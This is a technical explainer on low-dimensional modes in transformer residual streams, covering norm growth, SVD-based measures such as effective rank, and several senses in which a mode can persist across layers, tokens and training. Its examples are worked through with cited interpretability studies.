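# Low-dimensional modes in transformer residual streams and how long they persist across layers

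## The residual stream as a table of tokens and channels

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a list of numbers, and revises those lists in a series of layers. It then uses the final lists to compute a probability for every possible next token. After each layer, the lists form a table with one row per token and one column per channel, where a channel is a position in the list. This table is called the residual stream. The term also refers to the sequence of states that a single token's row goes through from layer to layer.

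Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 channels. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore fills a table of about four million numbers, and fills a new one after every layer. A single column rarely means much. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, describe the channels as bookkeeping coordinates of a shared workspace rather than separate computational elements. Researchers therefore look for directions that combine many columns. A mode is a direction, or a small group of directions, that recurs across tokens, texts or layers, and its coefficient is the amount of it in a given row. Researchers hope that a few modes can summarise most of the table. Whether they can, and whether a mode at one layer is still present ten layers later, depends on how a transformer builds the table.

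### How a layer changes the table

Each row of the first table is one token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for that vocabulary item regardless of the surrounding text. Every layer then applies an attention block and a feed-forward block.

Attention is the only block that moves information between rows. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the arithmetic for models that generate text from left to right. For position i, an attention head gives a weight to each position up to i, multiplies the rows at those positions by its own matrix, and adds the weighted sum to row i. A layer has many heads and adds up their outputs. The feed-forward block processes each row separately. It multiplies the row by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and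 adds the result to the row.

The feed-forward output is a sum of the rows of the second matrix, each scaled by one of the intermediate numbers. The rows stay the same after training and only the scales depend on the text, which is one reason to expect recurring directions.

Llama models apply the two blocks in sequence, while GPT-J and Pythia, two older open models, apply them in parallel, as *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) points out. Either way, with f standing for everything that layer l adds, the update is

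h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)).

For a single row, f also depends on the earlier rows, because of attention. Applying the update over and over, from the embedding h(0) to the last of L layers, gives

h(L) = h(0) + f(h(0)) + f(h(1)) + … + f(h(L−1)),

where each f belongs to its own layer. The final state is the embedding plus the sum of all layer outputs, with no approximation. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, trace this way of looking at transformers to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist and credit Elhage and colleagues with popularising it, in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

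### Why the sum suggests persistence, and why it guarantees nothing

Each layer adds to the row instead of replacing it, so a vector that layer 3 adds is still a term in the sum at layer 30, and no later layer has to copy it forward. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, illustrate the effect of residual connections with a network of three linear layers. Without residual connections, the output is W₃W₂W₁x, so if one matrix shrinks a component of its input, the next matrix receives the smaller component. With them, the output is (I + W₃)(I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, where I is the identity matrix. This expands into eight terms, one of which is x itself.

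Addition also keeps successive states similar, whatever the layers compute. Even if every layer adds a vector of the same length at right angles to everything before it, the states after layers 16 and 32 have a cosine similarity of √(16/32), or about 0.71, because they share the first sixteen additions. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) uses orthogonal additions as a baseline. It defines effective depth as a soft count of the distinguishable states that a stack of L layers goes through. For orthogonal additions this is 2L/(L + 1), which is below two however deep the stack. Fifteen of the sixteen models measured in the paper have an even lower effective depth, largely because the updates in trained models correlate with one another. Since addition produces high similarity between layers by default, that similarity is weak evidence that any particular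 mode has survived.

The sum has a more basic problem as an argument for persistence, which is that its later terms depend on its earlier ones. A note titled *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* works this through for a vector v added at layer q. If all the other terms stayed as they were, the final state would move by exactly v. They do not stay as they were, because every later block now receives a different input. Writing h′ for the altered states, the final state is

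h′(L) = h(L) + v + Σ [f(h′(l)) − f(h(l))], summed over the layers from q onwards.

The architecture does not force the bracketed differences to be small or to point in a harmless direction. They can amplify v, add something unrelated to it, or cancel it. For example, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes components in a four-layer model that remove an earlier attention head's output by adding its negative. The sum remains exact in all of these cases. A network with no residual connections also fits the formula, with a weight of zero on every layer but the last (see the note on linearity), so the form of the equation cannot explain why information persists across layers. In practice, additive edits often do carry through to the output, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easier to learn, but this is a property of trained models that has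 to be established by experiment in each case.

### Layer normalisation

In most current models, each block normalises its input rows before using them. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of a row's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each channel by learned amounts. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both methods, the division gives every row a length of √d, where d is the number of channels, so the rows differ only in direction before the learned scaling.

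Normalisation applies to a copy of the row, so the row in the stream keeps its length, and the block adds its output to that row. This arrangement is called "pre-norm"; the earliest transformers normalised after each block instead. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), pre-norm makes the next computation depend far more on a row's direction than on its scale. Two rows that differ only in length therefore get practically the same update, but it turns the longer row less. For example, an update of length 5 at right angles to the row turns a row of length 10 by 27 degrees and a row of length 100 by 3 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge argue that the block cannot correct for this because normalisation has removed the length from its input.

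The same arithmetic applies to modes already in the stream. If a mode keeps a coefficient of 5 while the row grows from length 20 to length 200, its coefficient in the normalised row falls to a tenth of what it was. The mode has therefore persisted perfectly as measured by its raw coefficient, but has mostly faded as measured by its normalised one.

### How fast the norm grows

Rows get longer with depth. When an update u is added to a row h, the new squared length (the squared norm) is |h|² + 2h·u + |u|², so only an update that points far enough against h can shorten the row. If all updates have the same length, the norm grows like the square root of the number of layers when they are at right angles to the row, and linearly when they are aligned with it. For the norm to grow by a constant percentage per layer, the updates must get longer too. A lemma in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free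 Transformers* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, this happens automatically in a residual network without normalisation. With normalisation, this lengthening has to come from the weights or the direction of the inputs.

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of the residual stream grows by a constant percentage per layer. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, it rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. They preferred the explanation that a block can overshadow old content more easily than it can cancel it. To cancel a vector exactly, a block must add its negative at the right length, but it never receives that length. Old content fades without such precision if each block adds new content at a slightly larger scale. In support, they showed that the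 matrices of the attention heads grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and that the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 to 43 give steadily larger outputs even for random inputs. They did not claim to understand the mechanism fully. They also found that in some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm fell over part of the depth.

Measurements on newer models all show the norm growing, but by widely different amounts. The figures below add to the GPT2-XL result with measurements from two 2026 preprints, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* and *Intrinsic Structure*.

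| Model | Layers compared | Growth in norm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 5 to 41 | about 4.9 times | Heimersheim and Turner |
| GPT-2 small | analysed range | 4.3 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | analysed range | 1.5 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | analysed range | 4.4 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | five sampled layers | 3.1 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
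| Llama | five sampled layers | 8.8 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | five sampled layers | 3.7 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

These numbers are only roughly comparable because the layer ranges differ, and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* deliberately excludes the final layers. That exclusion may matter a good deal. In Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports slow growth through the early and middle layers, then a sharp rise in roughly the last quarter. A single percentage growth rate per layer, which fitted GPT2-XL, would fit this pattern badly.

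The ratio of each layer's output to the stream it joins shows more clearly how growth affects the influence of later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this ratio in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* It held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Later layers could in principle compensate with larger weights, but most training runs discourage this through weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

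Researchers disagree about whether the growth of the residual stream's norm is a defect. Figliolia and Millidge think it is, and report lower training loss from an architecture in which a layer's influence does not depend on that norm. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports gains from a method that increases the growth, leaving its 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model with four times the final variance of the ordinary one. The two results may be compatible. LayerRoPE learns to amplify what each block adds, so its late updates can stay large relative to the stream even as the stream grows, and that ratio is probably what matters. However, each group tested its own design.

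### Finding the dominant directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for finding the strongest directions in a table. It rewrites the table as a sum of simple tables, each formed by multiplying one direction in channel space by one coefficient per token. The directions are perpendicular to one another, and SVD ranks them by their singular values. The square of a direction's singular value is the sum of its squared coefficients over all tokens.

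Here is a table small enough to do by hand, with four tokens and three channels.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 4 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Tokens 1, 2 and 4 are all multiples of (2, 1, 0), so the first direction is that vector scaled to length one, about (0.89, 0.45, 0). The coefficients of the four tokens along it are √5, 2√5, 0 and −√5, and their squares add up to 30, the first squared singular value. The second direction is channel 3. Only token 3 has a nonzero coefficient along it, which is 1, so the second squared singular value is 1. The third is zero. The three values add up to 31, the sum of all the squared entries in the table, and the first direction accounts for 30/31 of that, or about 97%.

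This calculation uses the uncentred table. Many analyses first subtract each column's mean, which here changes the squared singular values to about 25.1 and 0.7 and leaves the share at 97%. Centring would change the result much more in a table whose rows all share a large component.

The first direction holds 97% of the variance, but if we rebuild the table from it alone, tokens 1, 2 and 4 come back exactly and token 3 becomes a row of zeros. The share is still high because long rows count for more, and token 3 is a short row. The next block would normalise the rows before using them, which would make token 3 as long as the others. If we scale every row to length one before applying SVD, the squared singular values become 3 and 1, and the leading share drops to 75%. This scaling changes how much each token counts but leaves the directions the same. So a share of variance means little unless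 the researchers also state how they treated the rows and columns.

### Effective rank

The rank of a table is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is 2 in the example. In tables from real models, nearly every singular value is at least slightly above zero, so rank alone is not informative. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a soft count instead. In the version with squares, one divides each squared singular value by their total to get shares pₖ, computes the entropy −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, and takes its exponential. A table with m equally strong directions and no others has an effective rank of m. The four-token table has an effective rank of 1.15.

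Roy and Vetterli used the plain singular values, which would give an effective rank of 1.54 for the same table. Fernando and Guitchounts square them, which gives strong directions more weight. From here on, "effective rank" means the squared version. Multiplying the whole table by a constant changes neither version, so uniform growth of the norm doesn't affect effective rank, though growth that is larger for some tokens than others does.

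A low effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the sum of squares, but the weak directions may still matter to the output because later weights can amplify them. Suppose a table has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. The squares add up to 199, so the strong direction has a share of just over half and each of the others has about half a percent. The entropy is 2.98 and the effective rank is about 20. A table with exactly twenty equal directions would score almost the same. Removing the strong direction from the first table raises its effective rank from about 20 to 99. (The unsquared version of the measure gives 88 for the original table.) Trained models contain outliers of this kind, called "massive activations". In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues found a 310-fold spike in the norm of the first position.

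### More features than channels

SVD has another limitation that better weighting does not remove. Its directions are all at right angles to one another, and a space of 4,096 channels has room for at most 4,096 such directions. A language model may need to represent far more features (properties of the text such as a topic, a grammatical role or the name of a city), and it can fit them in by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. *Residual Stream & Directions*, a set of personal notes, explains that the resulting interference is manageable as long as only a few features are active at once.

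An example with three features in two channels shows how overlap affects SVD. The feature directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The table has three tokens, each with a different feature active at strength 1. Both squared singular values are then 1.5, so any pair of perpendicular directions fits equally well, and no such pair can include more than one of the three features. The overlap also makes coefficients ambiguous. If the second and third features are both active at strength 1 in one token, its row is (−1, 0), the same as if the first feature were active at strength −1. The direction that SVD ranks first may therefore blend several features, and a single feature may be split across two SVD directions.

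## What counts as a mode, and what it means for one to persist

A direction alone does not fully describe a mode. A full description has three parts: a direction v in channel space, a profile over tokens and a profile over layers. In the simplest case, the mode contributes

a(l) · c(i) · v

to the row of token i at layer l. Here c(i) is how strongly the mode applies to that token, and a(l) scales it up or down for the whole layer. Suppose a model marks French text along v. Then c(i) might be 2 for tokens in French passages and 0 for all others, while a(l) climbs from 0 at layer 4 to 1 at layer 10 and stays there. A French token's coefficient, a(l)·c(i), would be 1 at the layer where a(l) is 0.5, and 2 from layer 10 onwards.

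Real modes may not separate this cleanly. The direction can change with depth, or the high coefficients can shift to different tokens as later layers take in more context. Asking whether a mode persists therefore means asking which of its parts stay the same between two layers, and researchers who report persistence have often held different parts fixed.

Some modes need several directions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel, each with a state that varies in two dimensions. During training, the number of dimensions the activations occupied fell to about ten, with a plane for each process, perpendicular to the others. Representing every joint state would have taken 242 dimensions. Any two perpendicular directions in a process's plane describe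 it equally well, so the plane is a better candidate for the mode than either direction.

### Four kinds of mode

**High-variance directions** come from SVD, usually after centring. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) pooled the rows from all layers of six open models and scaled each row to length one. Thirty directions accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance, depending on the model. When layers are pooled, a direction can rank high even if it doesn't distinguish any two tokens at the same layer. For example, if layer 16 adds the same vector to every token, that vector separates rows from before and after that layer.

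**Sparse features** come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild each row from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and the number that scales it is the feature's activation. Unlike SVD directions, features don't have to be orthogonal to each other.

**Eigenvectors of a fitted map** come from finding one matrix A for which A·h(l) is close to h(l+1) at every layer. A multiplies each eigenvector by a factor λ, so the eigenvector's coefficient in h should be λⁿ times as large after n layers. This method is usually called dynamic mode decomposition.

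**High-sensitivity directions** are those along which a small change to the stream has the largest effect on later layers. Fernando and Guitchounts find them by multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that turns a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output.

These methods can disagree even on a two-channel stream with a linear layer. Suppose the layer maps (a, b) to (a + 3b, 0.9b), and a and b vary independently across tokens, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Channel 1 then holds 99% of the variance. The layer's eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (−30, 1), both within two degrees of channel 1. But a change of 1 in channel 1 keeps its length, while a change of 1 in channel 2 grows to length 3.1. The most sensitive direction is 17 degrees from channel 2, which the variance ranking puts last. An SAE might return different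 directions from all of these, depending on which values of a and b occur together.

### What recurrence requires

SVD returns a first direction for any table, even one of noise, so researchers have to show that a mode recurs. The basic test is to find the direction on one set of texts and measure it on another. If it captured 20% of the variance in the first set, it should capture about as much in the second. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) runs a related check by resampling its data many times and recomputing the subspaces, which change little compared with random ones.

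To count as recurrent across layers, a mode must also reappear at layers that weren't used to choose it. This is hard to test for sparse features, because two SAEs can represent the same data with different features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matches features from different dictionaries when their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. In one set of dictionaries with 32,768 entries, only 50% of the features had a match after changing nothing but the number of features allowed per input. With 512 entries, 76% did.

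If half of a dictionary's features fail to reappear after a change in one training setting, a 50% match between separate dictionaries for layers 10 and 11 would not show that the model had lost anything between those layers, because differences in training alone could explain the mismatch. Training one dictionary on several layers at once removes the need to match features between dictionaries.

### Five senses of persistence

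The table below defines the five senses for a layer l and a later layer m. The last column gives a null baseline, the value expected from chance or from addition alone. The √(l/m) baselines assume that each layer's addition has the same typical size and is unrelated to all the others.

| What persists | Measure | Null baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Cosine of h(l) and h(m) | √(l/m) |
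| A direction or subspace | Average squared cosine of the principal angles | k/d for random k-dimensional subspaces of d channels |
| A coefficient | Correlation, over tokens, of v·h(l) and v·h(m) | √(l/m) |
| Decodable information | Accuracy at layer m of a linear probe trained at layer l (fixed) or at layer m (refitted) | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
| An injected perturbation | v·(h′(m) − h(m))/α, after adding αv at layer l | 1 if later blocks do not react; otherwise the result for random directions |

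### Similarity of whole states

Cosine compares one token's row at two layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole tables. For tables H and H′ with centred columns,

CKA = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H′ᵀH′‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. CKA is 1 whenever one table is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 1 while using entirely different directions, provided that the tokens keep the same arrangement relative to one another.

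CKA is also well above zero for unrelated data unless there are far more rows than channels. For two independent tables of Gaussian noise, each with n rows and d channels, it averages about d/(n + d), or 0.29 for 10,000 rows and 4,096 channels. This is probably why Gahtan and colleagues got an effective depth of only 26% of the number of layers in a test with independently generated layers, where a perfect measure would have given 100%.

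A few extreme rows can also distort the comparison. Gahtan and colleagues averaged the rows of each passage before computing CKA. Of their sixteen models, only Gemma-3-12B had layers that measured as less similar than orthogonal additions would make them. This exception disappeared when they scaled each token's row to length one before averaging. Even with such controls, whole-state similarity cannot show which modes produced it.

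### Overlap of directions and subspaces

The overlap of two single directions is their squared cosine. For subspaces, it depends on the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle available among vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two k-dimensional subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB, and

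overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k = ‖AᵀB‖²/k.

For example, two planes that share one direction and are otherwise 60 degrees apart have cosines of 1 and 0.5, which gives an overlap of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

A random unit vector in d dimensions has on average 1/d of its squared length in each channel, and so k/d in any k-dimensional subspace. This chance value is about 0.004 for 16 dimensions out of 4,096.

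*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* squares the cosines, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) average them without squaring, which raises the chance value for the same 16 dimensions to about 0.05. An overlap of 0.05 is therefore thirteen times chance if the cosines are squared, but only at chance if they are not.

Angles can mislead in the opposite direction. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees between very small random subspaces of a stream with about 4,000 channels. Two three-dimensional subspaces whose principal angles are all 80 degrees look almost perpendicular, but their overlap is 0.03, forty times the level expected by chance in a stream of that size.

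Random subspaces are also an easy baseline to beat, because real activations do not spread evenly over all channels. If the activations at two layers occupied the same 20 dimensions, two 8-dimensional subspaces chosen at random within them would overlap by 8/20, or 0.4, rather than 8/4,096. An overlap above 8/4,096 would then show only that both subspaces came from the same model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses a stricter control. It compares the subspaces of features that are active on many tokens, at different layers, with subspaces built from 100 randomly chosen, less active features of the same model. These control subspaces are nearly perpendicular at every pair of layers.

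A similarity can also be far above chance and still be weak. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares feature directions between the first two layers of a model. Features that respond to a single token have a similarity 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, against 4.0 for features with mixed meanings. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If the random pairs behaved this way, 10.7 standard deviations would be a cosine of 0.39 in a model with 768 dimensions and 0.17 in one with 4,096. The result supports a difference between the two groups, but it does not establish that either group kept its direction.

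### Survival of the coefficient

This measure fixes v and tracks each token's coefficient v·h(l) across layers. Correlation shows whether tokens with high coefficients at one layer still have high ones at another, but it is unaffected by shifting or rescaling all the coefficients together. The ratio of their average sizes detects some of these changes.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) applied the correlation to single channels of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of each of 1,000 texts. They recorded the stream before every attention and feed-forward block, which gave 64 states. Correlations between neighbouring states were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. They describe this continuity as unexpected, since nothing in the architecture makes individual channels special.

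The additive baseline already predicts that adjacent states will be highly correlated, and more so with depth. The predicted correlation between states l and l + 1 is √(l/(l + 1)), which is 0.71 between the first and second states, 0.82 between the second and third, and 0.99 near the end. This is only a rough guide, because real updates are neither independent nor equal in size. Evidence that a channel preserves something in particular would have to come from the difference between the measured correlations and this baseline.

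### Decoding by a fixed or a refitted probe

A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·h + b from a row h and predicts, for example, that the text is French if the result is positive. Researchers can train a probe at one layer and keep w and b fixed at the others, or refit them at every layer. If the refitted probe succeeds where the fixed one fails, the information is still there in linear form, but its direction, scale or offset has changed.

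Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, ran both tests on an 8-layer transformer trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. Each of their 243 probes predicts whether a given digit is present in a given row, column or box. Probes trained at layers 4 to 7 have almost perfect accuracy at one another's layers without retraining, while probes trained at layers 1 to 3 fail at all later layers. The model has not yet formed this representation in the early layers, so these failures are not evidence of drift.

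A second test in the same paper shows that a fixed probe can fail even when its direction still works. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes at the end of the puzzle's clues and applied them to later tokens, as the model filled in the grid. Accuracy fell towards zero, but the probes still ranked every case where the digit was present above every case where it was absent. The error came from b, which was fitted to a nearly empty grid and so set the threshold in the wrong place for a nearly full one. The same thing can happen between layers when the norm grows, so a fixed probe should be scored on its ranking as well as its accuracy.

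The cosine between two probes' weight vectors is a poor substitute for testing the probes. Suppose the information lies along v, and no row has any component along u, an orthogonal vector of the same length. Then v and v + u give identical results on every row, although their cosine is only 0.71. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for probes that predict a model's preferences. From layer 29 onwards, the weight vectors have cosines of 0.5 or more, which puts them up to 60 degrees apart, yet the probes predict well at one another's layers. They predict much worse when trained in one half of the network and tested in the other.

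Refitting can also mislead, because a refitted probe can succeed when the model has erased the information and then recomputed it from the text, in which case no mode persisted. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks continuity by treating a concept's direction as a path through the layers, of which a probe at one layer captures only one point.

### Survival of an injected perturbation

The previous measures use only the unaltered stream. To test how later layers affect a mode, researchers add αv to a row at layer l, run the remaining layers, and compare the altered states h′ with the originals. The projection v·(h′(m) − h(m))/α is 1 if the addition does not change the later blocks' outputs.

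In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The cosine similarity between the altered and original states rose back towards 1 over later layers, and the projection decayed roughly exponentially. They conclude that the network actively reduces the perturbation.

The cosine is weak evidence that later blocks cancel the perturbation, because it also returns towards 1 when the perturbation survives unchanged and the row grows longer. The projection onto v is much better evidence, since it falls only if later blocks add something that points against v.

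A perturbation can affect other directions even as its projection onto the injected direction falls. After Hahami and colleagues injected a direction at layer 2, it faded over later layers, but the model's intermediate predictions became a better guide to which of five sentences they had altered. Accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 72% by layer 20, compared with 20% for chance.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found a similar split with steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Vectors trained for different layers improved reasoning by similar amounts, but an early vector does not appear to turn into something like the later ones as it passes through the network. The change it caused in the stream soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, even though its effect on behaviour persisted.

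### Three cases

Simple calculations show how far these measures can come apart.

In the first case, a mode has a coefficient of +1 or −1 at each token, and its direction turns by 30 degrees per layer in a fixed plane. The coefficient along the original direction shrinks to 0.87 of its starting value after one layer, 0.5 after two and zero after three. At that point the direction has zero overlap with the original, and a fixed probe cannot separate the tokens, but a refitted probe still separates them perfectly. After six layers the direction has reversed. Its overlap with the original is 1 again because the overlap is squared, but a fixed probe gets every token wrong. The plane stays the same, so its overlap with the starting plane is 1 at every layer.

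In the second case, a component keeps its direction and its size of 1 while the norm of the stream grows by 5% per layer. After 32 layers the norm is 1.05³² = 4.76 times as large, so the component's relative size has fallen to 21% of its initial value. A fixed probe is unaffected on the raw rows, as long as nothing else has grown along its direction, but it may fail on normalised rows. If the component was 1 in some tokens and 0 in others, and the probe's threshold was 0.5, the 1s have shrunk to 0.21 and the probe classes every token as lacking the component. It still ranks the tokens perfectly, as in the Sudoku model.

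Finally, suppose every state contains the same vector, whatever the text. The vector's direction has an overlap of 1 between any two layers and its coefficient never changes, but it carries no information about the input. It can also make unrelated states look alike. If the shared vector has length 10, and each text adds a vector of length 1 that is orthogonal to it and to the vectors other texts add, the states of any two texts have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the average state reduces this to about zero.

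| Measure | Turning direction, after 3 layers | Fixed size in a growing stream, after 32 layers | Same vector in every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient relative to the start | 0 | 1 raw, 0.21 normalised | 1 raw |
| Fixed probe | Chance | Perfect on raw rows | Chance |
| Refitted probe | Perfect | Perfect | Chance |

### Persistence along the text

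"Persistence" can also mean that a mode lasts from one token to the next within a single layer. The residual sum carries a mode from layer to layer by default, but it does not run from token to token. A mode therefore stays strong over 100 tokens only if the text keeps producing it or attention keeps copying it from earlier tokens.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this with

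R(τ) = (p(τ) − p̄) / (p(0) − p̄),

where p(τ) is the average projection of the stream on a feature's direction τ tokens after the feature was active, and p̄ is the average over all tokens. R is 1 if the signal is fully retained and 0 if it has returned to its usual level. In one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, R fell more slowly in natural documents than in texts spliced together from sentences of different documents. The difference is a sign that features carry something about the document as a whole, since both kinds of text keep individual sentences intact.

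Luo and colleagues then trained an SAE that stores a running average of each feature's activations. At each token, the stored value becomes λ times the old value plus (1 − λ) times the new activation, and training sets λ separately for each feature. With λ at 0.9, the contribution of a past activation halves in about 7 tokens. At the maximum allowed λ, 0.999, it halves in about 700. After training, most features had fast decay and a small group had slow decay.

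The slow features were tested on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. A probe trained on the slow features at the end of the suspicious passage kept more of its accuracy up to 350 tokens later than probes trained on the fast features or the raw stream. Part of this advantage comes from the memory that the SAE adds, so it does not measure what the model retains. The R(τ) results for ordinary SAEs, which have no memory, are cleaner evidence of the model's own retention.

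High variance is a poor guide to whether a direction persists, in the sense that its coefficients stay correlated along a document. In a preliminary experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about 31 directions accounted for roughly 80% of the persistence in excess of random directions, and shuffling the tokens removed nearly all of it. The directions of highest variance typically lost their correlation after a single token. The 31 persistent directions had only 9% of their squared length within the span of the 31 highest-variance directions. That is about seven times the chance value of 31/2,304, but the two subspaces are still mostly separate. The persistent directions seemed to track things like formatting and the type of web page. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for other layers or models.

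### Persistence over training

A mode can also persist from one stage of training to another. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features between checkpoints by the tokens on which they were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5, and did not use direction to match them. About 50 features in each model stayed matched through most of training. Of these, 73% in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M were present after the first 1% of training.

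The token profiles of these features settled early, while their directions started out almost unrelated to the final ones and took most of training to approach them. This resembles the turning direction in the first case above, but over training steps instead of layers. The directions still mattered, since prediction error rose about as much when Stecher and colleagues put the early directions back into the final SAEs as when they removed the features.

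Evidence that persistence itself makes a feature important is less consistent. In Pythia-410M, removing the persistent features raised prediction error by 0.52 nats, while removing less stable features of similar breadth raised it by 0.14. In Pythia-160M, the figures were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both models are from the same family, and the comparison comes from one group's preprint.

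## Finding modes by variance, and the strong channels that distort the result

Directions can be ranked by variance with one SVD of a set of stored states, without labels or training. If the columns are centred first, this is principal component analysis (PCA), and the directions are called principal components. The computation is quick, but the researcher has to make several choices that can make the same model appear to have two dominant directions or a hundred.

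### The procedure

1. Run the model on many texts and store its rows at the chosen layers, either for every token or only for the last token of each text.
2. Subtract each column's mean. Otherwise the first direction may mostly follow the average state, which is the same for every token.
3. Decide whether to rescale. Dividing each row by its length gives all tokens equal weight, and dividing each column by its standard deviation does the same for channels.
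4. Apply SVD.
5. Choose how many directions to keep.
6. Measure how much variance those directions capture in new texts.

Step 5 has no standard answer. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) counts the dominant directions in six ways. The table below gives all six counts for the earlier example of a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1.

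| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Stable rank (sum of squared singular values, divided by the largest) | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio (1 divided by the sum of squared shares) | 3.9 |
| Effective rank | 20 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 81 |
| Directions needed for 95% | 91 |
| Directions needed for 99% | 99 |

All six counts describe the same numbers correctly, but they give different weight to weak directions. A claim that a stream has "about four dimensions" therefore means little unless the reader knows which count was used.

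The result also depends on the choice of texts. Guda measured the participation ratio of the leading directions in ten instruction-tuned models, after removing each state's component along the direction for the predicted token. The ratio averaged 4.0 on prompts with single-token answers and 13.6 on story openings in the same models, so a low ratio may reflect a narrow set of prompts.

Some directions also look strong by chance. In pure noise with n rows and d channels, the strongest direction has about (1 + √(d/n))² times the average variance, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. This is about 2.7 times for 10,000 rows and 4,096 channels. For real activations, shuffling each column separately gives a better baseline, because it keeps each channel's variance but destroys the correlations between channels.

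Step 6 guards against overfitting. After centring, 1,000 states span at most 999 dimensions, so 999 components reconstruct them perfectly even if the states are noise. The new data should consist of whole texts left out of the fit, because tokens from the same text share content.

### One basis per layer, one for all layers, or a tensor

With several layers, the researcher also has to decide which states share a set of directions.

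Researchers can avoid assuming that modes persist by fitting each layer separately. For example, they can find the leading directions at layers 10 and 11 independently and then measure their overlap. Comparing directions one by one can hide persistence when two of them have nearly equal variance, because small differences in the data can then swap their ranks or rotate them within the plane they span. The first components of the two layers could be perpendicular even though the plane is the same. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the leading directions avoids this problem, provided there is a clear gap between the singular values of the last direction included and the first one left out.

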